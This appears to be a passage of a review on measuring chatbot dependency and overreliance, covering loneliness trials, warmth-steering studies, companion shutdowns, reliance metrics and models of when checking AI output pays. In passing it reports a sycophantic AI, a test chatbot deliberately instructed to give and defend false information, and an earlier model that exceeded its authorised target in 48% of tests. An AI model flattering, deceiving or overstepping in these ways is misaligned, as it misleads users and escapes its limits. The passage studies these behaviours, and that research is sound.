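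Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges that people don't think of as social, such as ringing their mother for a recipe. During the experiment, some participants went back to asking family, friends and colleagues.

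A dependency questionnaire would miss this effect. The man with the recipe doesn't crave ChatGPT, has never tried to cut down and wouldn't mind an outage, so he would disagree with nearly every item. Using ChatGPT could still make him slightly lonelier. The experiment provides some evidence of this. At the follow-up, the two groups differed significantly in loneliness but not in problematic use. The effect of giving up AI on loneliness also didn't vary with daily time spent using it, although it was larger for people with older accounts.

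The explanation about small exchanges is plausible but uncertain. Only 7.7% of the two-week group's comments about their social lives explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42.3% described little or no change. Participants also knew they had given something up, so some may have treated the two weeks as a fresh start and made a point of seeing friends. The one-day control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

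A larger share of the control group (26%) than of the two-week group (14%) dropped out, probably because the control group had much less money at stake. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this difference. The experiment included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which presumably excluded many of the most dependent users.

### Wanting and liking

Most of these outcomes concern how people's lives are going. Researchers can also look for dependency as it develops, by checking whether people come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. In addiction research, *liking* is the pleasure someone gets from an experience and *wanting* is the drive to have it again.

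Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in a randomised trial of 2,028 British adults. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the model act warmer and more eager for a relationship, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Each participant talked to an assigned version, ranging from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others government policy.

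At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions reported 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship.

To avoid relying only on questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Some were probably just being polite. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as in a separate group who had talked to it only once. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to these groups, so other differences between them could have contributed.

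The paper classes 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less (*When the market asks no price* gives the figure as 23.4%). But people's ratings drift up and down for many reasons. In the paper's classification, wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by chance, so 23.0% can't be taken as the share of people who were becoming dependent.

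The comparison between randomly assigned groups is much better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of roughly four percentage points. The difference was larger, about one in 11, between people who talked to a warm version about personal matters and people who talked to a cold version about policy. These results suggest that design can push some people towards wanting a chatbot more than they enjoy it. They don't show that anyone had lost control, since participants were following a schedule that the researchers set.

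The warm versions also did not affect emotional or social health over the month. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

The payment someone would accept to give up AI could also measure wanting. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask participants how many euros they would need to go without it for a week, and noted beforehand that this amount might rise even if well-being didn't.

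### How the design can reverse the headline

| Study | Time | Comparison | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Doing nothing | Loneliness straight afterwards | Chatbot helps |
| UBC News | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | Loneliness | Only texting a student helps |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Loneliness | Giving up AI helps slightly |
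| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | Attachment; emotional and social health | More attachment, no change in health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Loneliness and life satisfaction | Chatbot harms |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Different levels of use | Emotional isolation; social connection | Isolation rises; no significant change in connection |

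Chatbots may help for a few minutes and harm over a month, but the studies in the table also used different chatbots, people and instructions, so duration may not explain their different results. The best evidence that a study's design affects its conclusion comes from results that change within a single study.

**Control conditions.** In the 15-minute experiment, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness compared with doing nothing, but no more than talking to a stranger did. Which comparison is more relevant depends on what the chatbot would replace. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month of conversations with an AI, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, because the difference came from an improvement in the policy group. The personal conversations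 could therefore be described as harmful or neutral, depending on the comparison group.

Whether chatbot use appears harmful depends on the outcome measured. Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that warm chatbots make people attached but do no measurable damage to their health. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but did not improve mood, so measuring only mood would have missed the effect.

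Other effects may appear first in how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which people discussed personal situations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI at all. The flattering AI had the effect described in the title. Someone could score low for dependency and not yet feel lonelier, but already find talking to her sister more of an effort.

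De Freitas and colleagues found the chatbot group less lonely after their daily chat, but they would probably have reported no benefit if they had asked only beforehand. When to measure loneliness depends on the purpose. An hour of relief could be very valuable to someone in a crisis at night, but a health service that wants to reduce chronic loneliness needs an effect that lasts until the next day.

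### When a companion disappears

Some researchers treat company decisions to shut down or change a chatbot as natural experiments, studying what happens when users lose it against their will. *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps* reports that the companion app Soulmate closed unexpectedly in September 2023, and that one dedicated user compared this to the death of a friend. A few months earlier, Replika had abruptly removed erotic role play, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

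*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and his team of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 changes. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "suicide".

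Such posts deserve to be taken seriously, but they aren't clinical assessments, and Reddit users aren't typical. As in the earlier study of r/ChatGPT, the mix of people posting may also have changed, so it would help to follow the same users before and after the update.

The larger difficulty is that distress at losing a chatbot could mean at least three things. It could be withdrawal from the activity, grief for a particular character, or a complaint from a customer who has lost something he paid for or relied on. All three can produce a furious post at two in the morning, but they should respond differently to later events:

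| | Withdrawal | Grief | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a similar chatbot help? | Yes, quite quickly | Not much, because it is someone else | Yes, if it does the same job |
| Would a refund or an apology help? | No | Hardly | Often |
| Does a two-hour outage cause distress? | Yes, in severe cases | Little, if the character will be back | Irritation |
| Does it matter if the character changes but the app still works? | Less | A great deal | Only if a useful feature has gone |

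The cases differ in what users lost. Soulmate's closure removed both the characters and the app, so withdrawal is hard to distinguish from grief in that case. After Replika's update, users could still talk for as long as they liked, so simple withdrawal is a less natural explanation. But the update removed a feature that adult subscribers valued, so some of the anger was presumably a complaint about losing it. Other users felt romantically rejected, and one person could easily have both reactions.

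Some independent evidence supports interpreting the distress as grief rather than withdrawal. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) says that users report grief comparable to that of losing a person, and calls for companies to design proper endings. If users are grieving, advance notice and a chance to say goodbye should reduce their distress, but these measures would do much less for someone in withdrawal.

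OpenAI's removal and later return of GPT-4o offer a way to test whether users who protested were grieving the model or mainly objected to having no choice. Lai (2026) studied the protest against the original removal, which came with little warning, in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. After the protests, OpenAI brought the model back as an option, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, The Decoder reports. If users mainly objected to having no choice, the return of the option should have satisfied even those who never went back to GPT-4o. If they were grieving, it should have comforted mostly those who did go back. With users' consent, researchers could check this by linking their posts to their chat histories.

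To identify withdrawal, researchers would need to record people's mood, sleep and urges to use the chatbot several times a day, starting before they lose access. The closest study so far is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI had no significant effect on emotional state. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% gave up AI completely. The result is evidence against widespread withdrawal among people who use ChatGPT mainly for productivity, but the participants were paid volunteers who knew they would get AI back. The same experiment with devoted users of companion apps could have very different results, and researchers would have to be ready to end it early for anyone who became seriously distressed.

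Even intense distress at losing a chatbot wouldn't show that using it had been bad for someone. If Ruth's companion were shut down, she might be miserable for months because it had made her evenings better. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions. Ruth's misery would come from losing the chatbot, so it would be a mistake for a study of shutdowns to count it as harm from using one.

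## How is overreliance measured when there is a right answer?

Emotional dependency has no clear test, but when a question has a right answer, researchers can test for overreliance by checking whether someone accepted a wrong answer from the AI. They score these mistakes in several ways, though, and the same person can rely too much on AI by one measure and too little by another.

### Trust and reliance

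*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else, and reliance as acting on their advice. Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). A bookkeeper who thinks a chatbot is often wrong may still copy its tax figure because the return is due in five minutes. Her colleague may trust the same chatbot but reject a figure that he knows is wrong.

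A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' own ratings of their trust and reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Behaviour can also change without a change in reported trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Among people whose first answer was wrong, those who saw explanations accepted correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. The two groups rated their trust almost identically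 (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7).

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. The method comes from research on how people use advice from other people. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether someone whose final answer matches the AI's followed its advice or already had the same answer.

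Suppose Helen, a trainee accountant, answers 100 yes/no questions about whether an expense is tax-deductible. Her first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 50 of them. Only the AI is right on 30, only Helen is right on 10, and neither is right on 10. Helen's first answers are therefore right on 60 questions and the AI's on 80, and the two disagree on 40.

Helen then sees the AI's answers. She adopts them in 24 of the 30 disagreements where the AI is right, and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. She keeps every answer that the AI agreed with, and her final score is 78. The main measures come out as follows:

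| Measure | How to calculate it | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the AI's ÷ initial disagreements | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 24/30 = 0.80 |
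| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The agreement fraction is the crudest of these measures. Helen would have agreed with the AI on 60 questions without seeing its advice, so most of her 0.90 isn't evidence of reliance. The switch fraction excludes those questions but doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. To separate them, Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both and gives the ideal value of each as 1. At those values, people would always adopt the AI's answer when only the AI was right and always keep their own when only they were right.

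For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far someone moves towards the AI's answer:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Helen estimates a bill at £400, the AI's estimate is £1,000 and she settles on £850, the weight of advice is 450/600, or 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Like the switch fraction, this measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

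Readers need to check how each study calculates its figures, because even a guide to the measures can get them wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice. With that formula, Helen would score 1.33, and someone who ignored the advice completely would have no score, because the calculation would divide by zero.

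### Three ways to classify the same answers

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They found three views of what should count.

Ten of the studies used the *traditional view*, which considers only the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Under this view, people should end up with the AI's answer when it is right and a different one when it is wrong. Another ten studies used the *appropriateness view*, from Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. Two studies used the *dominance view*, which considers whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

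These views classify Helen's answers differently:

| Helen's first answer | AI | Final answer | Questions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
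| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Helen overrelies on the AI 16 times on the traditional view, 6 times on the appropriateness view and 30 times on the dominance view. The dominance total includes 24 "beneficial" cases because that view counts any switch to the AI's answer as overreliance. In these cases Helen let the AI correct her mistakes, and most people would be surprised to hear that called overreliance.

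The more serious disagreement is about the ten questions that Helen and the AI both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all the same, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also argue that an AI that talks someone out of a right answer differs ethically, in an important way, from one that merely shares their mistake. This is a good reason not to blame the AI for all 16 errors, but the ten shared mistakes may not be harmless. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. Helen might have looked up a doubtful expense if the AI hadn't confirmed her guess.

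Even within one view, the choice of denominator can change the result a great deal. Helen accepted 80% of all the wrong advice she received, and she gave up her own right answer in 60% of the cases where she had been right and the AI wrong. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines overreliance as the number of right answers abandoned because of the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Helen's rate is then 6/40, or 15%.

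### One set of answers, opposite claims

Helen's results can make the AI look harmful or helpful, depending on which figures are reported. A critic could accurately report that she accepted four out of five of the AI's wrong answers. The company that made the AI could also accurately report that using it raised her score from 60 to 78 and led her to abandon a right answer on only 6 questions in 100.

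It isn't clear whether Helen relied on the AI too much or too little. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people over-rely on an AI when they follow it more often than it is right. Helen's final answers matched the AI's 90% of the time, but it was right only 80% of the time, so by that standard she relied on it too much. Yet copying every answer would have raised her score to 80%, which suggests that she relied on it too little.

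Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If a person keeps every answer on which they agreed with the AI, this requires:

RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

The left side is what the person adds by resisting wrong advice, and the right side is what they lose by rejecting good advice. For Helen, the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.20 × 30 = 6, so she finishes two points below the AI. This standard is demanding, because Helen's reliance doesn't count as appropriate even though she gained 18 points from the AI's help, which she would probably consider a success.

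*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to resolve the contradiction by separating how much people rely on AI from whether they rely on it for the right questions. It defines the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI, which is 0.75 for Helen. It then compares that level with what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information.

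How much Helen should have relied on the AI depends on how well she could tell good advice from bad. If she had no way to tell, she should have followed the AI in all 40 disagreements, because it was right in 30 of them, so she relied on it too little. If she had enough information to tell every time, she should have followed it only in the 30 disagreements where it was right. She did follow it 30 times, but in some of those it was wrong. If she had followed it in the right 30, she would have scored 90.

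This distinction affects what would help. Warning Helen that the AI makes mistakes might only make her reject more of its advice, good and bad alike. Learning which kinds of tax question it tends to get wrong would help her more. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Following the AI somewhat too often hurt participants' performance a little, but following it on the wrong questions hurt it much more.

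Accuracy alone can't distinguish these problems either, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. Suppose another trainee, Marcus, starts with the same answers as Helen and also scores 78. He never gives up a right answer, but he accepts the AI's correction in only 18 of the 30 cases where it would have helped. His RAIR is 0.60 and his RSR is a perfect 1, so he needs to listen to the AI more, while Helen needs to be more selective. His traditional overreliance rate is still 50%, because he and the AI made the same mistake on ten of the 20 questions the AI got wrong.

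Real experiments can be just as ambiguous. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 45% of disagreements and scored 56.9%, about ten points lower than if they had always followed the AI. People who overestimated their scores switched in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores accurately.

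Overconfidence may well make people ignore good advice, but the way He and colleagues classified people would produce some of this difference even if confidence had no effect. They classed people as overestimating if they guessed a higher score than they got, and rejecting good advice lowers a person's score.

### Stubbornness can look like good judgement

A high RSR doesn't necessarily mean that someone can recognise bad advice. A man who never changes his mind has a perfect RSR of 1, and a woman who copies every answer has a perfect RAIR. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, we can compare how often they adopt right and wrong answers when they disagree with the AI:

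RAIR − (1 − RSR)

The result is 0 for someone who ignores all advice, accepts all of it or tosses a coin. Helen adopts right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, so her result is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which means she can tell right answers from wrong ones, but not very well.

In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations adopted right answers 30% of the time and wrong ones 28%. They seem to have resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted advice in general. Schemmer and colleagues instead took their average RSR of 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With explanations the gap was larger, at 39% and 31%, so the explanations may have helped a little, although the change in RSR was not statistically significant.

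Other studies also give reasons to be cautious about explanations. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But in a comparison that separated right advice from wrong, people were no better at catching the AI's mistakes with explanations. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which examined many such experiments, found that explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance and sometimes make it worse.

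### From the laboratory to ordinary use

All these measures require a known right answer, which personal advice and long replies often lack. Even for factual questions, the results may not apply to people using a chatbot at work or at home.

One reason is that most participants aren't experts in the task. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they have little basis for rejecting bad advice about which ones are fake. An experienced accountant might catch errors that Helen misses, or be too confident to accept a correction.

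The stakes in these experiments are also low. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each right answer, on top of a fixed fee, and He and colleagues paid a bonus of 10 pence. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer is worth much more than the effort of checking. They might check an email to their boss more carefully than a label for a stranger's tweet. Experiments may therefore overstate how often people accept bad advice about things that matter to them. But people at work can be tired or in a hurry, and could check less than a participant with only 16 reviews to read.

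Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. This lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but the mistakes they invent may be easier or harder to notice than a real system's.

Even studies that use a real AI often show participants a higher share of wrong advice than the AI normally gives. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. They needed many mistakes to measure how people respond to them, but the results don't show how many errors people would make in ordinary use. If Helen still accepted 80% of wrong advice but the AI was wrong on only one question in 100, she would accept an average of 0.8 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 16.

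Helen might not keep accepting the same share of the AI's mistakes, however. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on highly capable AI and under-relied on less capable AI. Someone who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. As AI improves, people may therefore accept a larger share of its mistakes while making fewer mistakes overall. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that more capable systems' errors are harder to detect because their answers are more convincing.

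The two-step method can itself change how people treat the advice, because it asks them for a first answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer and found that they reduced overreliance. One of these, He and colleagues note, was to have people decide for themselves before they saw the advice. So the standard way of measuring overreliance is also a way of reducing it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer may have made their participants unusually reluctant to change their minds.

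Outside experiments, people seldom write down an answer before they ask a chatbot, and often they ask because they don't have one. Helen would probably just type in the question. Researchers would then have no initial disagreement to count, so they couldn't calculate her switch fraction, RAIR or RSR.

They could still estimate the AI's influence by randomly assigning people to answer with or without it. Suppose everyone in both groups is like Helen, and asking them for a first answer makes no difference. On the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, people without it would get 50% right and people with it would get 20%. On the other 80, they would get 62.5% and 92.5%. The AI would lower scores by 30 percentage points when it is wrong and raise them by 30 when it is right, which happens four times as often. This method measures how people would have done without the AI, but it can't identify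 which people the AI misled.

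## How can overreliance be recognised in open-ended use?

Each of Helen's tax questions had a correct yes-or-no answer, but most requests to chatbots don't. Suppose she asks for a two-page letter explaining to a client why he can't deduct his home office. The reply contains nine correct statements, one out-of-date income threshold and a tone that will annoy him. She fixes the tone and misses the threshold. Whether she relied on the chatbot appropriately depends on whether we judge the whole letter, each paragraph or each statement.

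Researchers also have no first answer from Helen to compare with her final one, because she asked for the letter to avoid drafting it herself. Other questions have no agreed answer, such as whether her client should leave the business to his son or his daughter.

### Proposals for better measures

Ibrahim and colleagues trace the difficulty of recognising overreliance to three features of language models. People use them over many turns, so there may be no single moment when someone accepts advice, and an early suggestion can shape everything that follows. Their outputs are long and can be partly right. People also use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success, such as fixing code and working through problems in a marriage.

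One of their three proposals is to measure how much of the AI's text ends up in the user's work, for example with *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. If Helen changes 40 words of a 400-word letter, the distance is 40 words, or 0.1 of the letter's length. This shows that she kept most of the letter, but not whether the wrong threshold was among the words she changed.

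Another proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. People would then be overreliant if they relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This could work for advice with no agreed answer, but it does not distinguish bad advice from bad luck. A woman who follows excellent interview advice and loses the job to a stronger candidate would count as overreliant. Ibrahim and colleagues count someone as underreliant only if using the model would have led to success. A similar condition for overreliance, that the person would have done better without the model, would solve much of the problem but would be hard to check.

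Their last proposal is to record other behaviour too, such as whether people click on sources, ask follow-up questions or feel more confident afterwards.

### Watching people work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They gave 77 participants, recruited from two universities, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

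- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The overreliance score was how much worse they did with it.
- They summarised a 700-word science article, for which the chatbot had 11 planted errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which it had 20, such as false admission prices. For this task and the summary, the score was the share of planted errors that survived in the participant's answer.

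Software divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones together. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed the researchers' checks for consistency, and 18 of those came with significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers interpreted them as five patterns:

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes with edits afterwards |
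| Starting (summary and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Reading the task carefully first |
| Consulting (ranking) | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolling quickly and pasting a long block | Correcting particular words |
| Doubting (ranking) | Hesitating, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | No distinctive pattern |

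These patterns are plausible, but they are weak evidence about any individual. The high-overreliance version of the consulting pattern came from seven people and the doubting pattern from nine. The researchers say they had too little data to build a predictive model. They also gave each stretch of behaviour the person's score for the whole task, so careful work counted as high overreliance if the person later pasted in everything the chatbot wrote.

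The scoring also creates part of the link between copying and overreliance. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors without editing it keeps all three. Someone who writes a very short summary will probably keep few errors even if she checks nothing, because the score divides by the number of errors planted rather than the number she saw. The researchers acknowledge that time pressure or boredom could also lead to hasty copying.

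Participants in the doubting pattern noticed that something was wrong. One asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and that it had convinced them. A researcher who counted follow-up questions as a sign of caution would have misclassified these people as cautious. Consulting an independent source is a better sign, since asking a chatbot to confirm its own mistake is not a reliable way to check it.

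### Is copying a fault when the answer is right?

This study deliberately used an inaccurate chatbot. With an accurate one, the person who pasted whole paragraphs would have finished early with a good itinerary, and the careful editor might have wasted ten minutes, even though their mouse movements could have been exactly the same. We therefore can't infer overreliance from copying unless we also know something about the quality of what people copied.

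But a right answer doesn't prove that relying on it was sensible. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating inappropriately. When they had language models look for it among 1,339 reported AI incidents, however, the criterion was relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. A pharmacist who copies a correct dose from a chatbot without looking it up may well have failed to verify it adequately, even though she has not accepted an incorrect output.

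Defining overreliance strictly, as accepting wrong answers, is better for counting mistakes, but a broader definition that includes leaving answers unchecked is better for judging habits. Researchers have to say which definition they are using, because the share of answers that people leave unchecked may be many times the share that they wrongly accept.

The broader idea also requires a standard for adequate checking. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI in legal work, proposes that verification be proportionate to the task and the tool. A lawyer should look up every case that a chatbot cites in a draft court filing, but needn't verify its suggestions about wording.

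### When is checking worth the effort?

People don't have time to check every answer an AI gives. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. Explanations also reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

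A short calculation shows when not checking is reasonable. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability q, and acting on a wrong answer costs L minutes. A check takes k minutes and catches a share s of errors. Checking is worthwhile if:

q × s × L > k

If a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the expected savings from checking, in minutes, are:

| Cost of a mistake | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time | Wrong 0.2% of the time |
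|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (a trip to a closed shop) | 1.6: accept | 0.3: accept | 0.03: accept |
| 10 hours (a tax return to redo) | 48: check | 9.6: check | 1.0: accept |
| 100 hours (a lost court case) | 480: check | 96: check | 9.6: check |

Whether a behaviour counts as overreliance can depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. Someone who never checks its tax answers is relying on it too much if 2% of them are wrong, but shows good judgement if 0.2% are.

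This is a serious objection to treating unchecked use as overreliance, and it gets stronger as models improve. The best current models are far more accurate than GPT-4, so many everyday questions that once deserved a check no longer do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tells users they can delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence. In one test, an earlier model without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test measured whether the model stays within its limits, not how often it is wrong about tax, which is what Helen needs to know. A model's error rate can also differ greatly between simple deductions and obscure ones.

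Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops the calculation by letting people choose how long to check. Suppose it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, R minutes to repair it, and c minutes to deal with it later if nobody finds it. Then checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above:

q† = κ / (c − R)

If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above this, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), which is about 12 minutes when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 4 minutes when it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, errors remain in about 0.85% of the finished work. So in this model, better AI makes a careful worker faster but no more accurate, until the error rate falls to the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile. A fall in checking time is therefore not by itself evidence that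 people are becoming more careless.

The calculation assumes that people know the error rate, but they usually don't. Suppose Helen thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is. If its true error rate is above 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but she loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra mistakes. If she instead underestimated its reliability by the same factor, she would lose only 7 minutes, so when in doubt she should check too much rather than too little.

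Finding out the error rate also takes work. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, Helen would have to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people learn the truth about an AI's accuracy only when they verify its answers. If that is right, someone who has stopped checking may not notice when she moves on to questions that the AI handles badly.

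A decision can also be rational for the user but bad for others. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of workers who have no biases. Suppose the AI in the table above is wrong 2% of the time, and each mistake loses Helen's firm ten hours but leads only to a 20-minute telling-off for Helen. A five-minute check would save the firm an average of 9.6 minutes and save Helen about 20 seconds. Skipping the check is therefore rational for Helen, even though the firm would be right to call it overreliance. The model also implies that better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employers, because it gives those workers a reason to stop checking.

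Neither model establishes how people behave. Lijo tested two predictions of the checking model, but on AI reviewers, not people. When told the true error rate, a reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted, but it switched between checking and not checking instead of adjusting gradually. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. To find out whether people respond the same way, researchers could tell one group the true error rate and another a false one.

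### Taking the AI away

Even someone who never accepts a wrong answer may become less able to manage without AI. A student who copies correct solutions all term makes no homework mistakes but may fail the exam. Ibrahim and colleagues call this longer-term pattern *overdependence* and distinguish it from individual errors of judgement. Researchers can look for it by letting people work with AI and then testing them without it.

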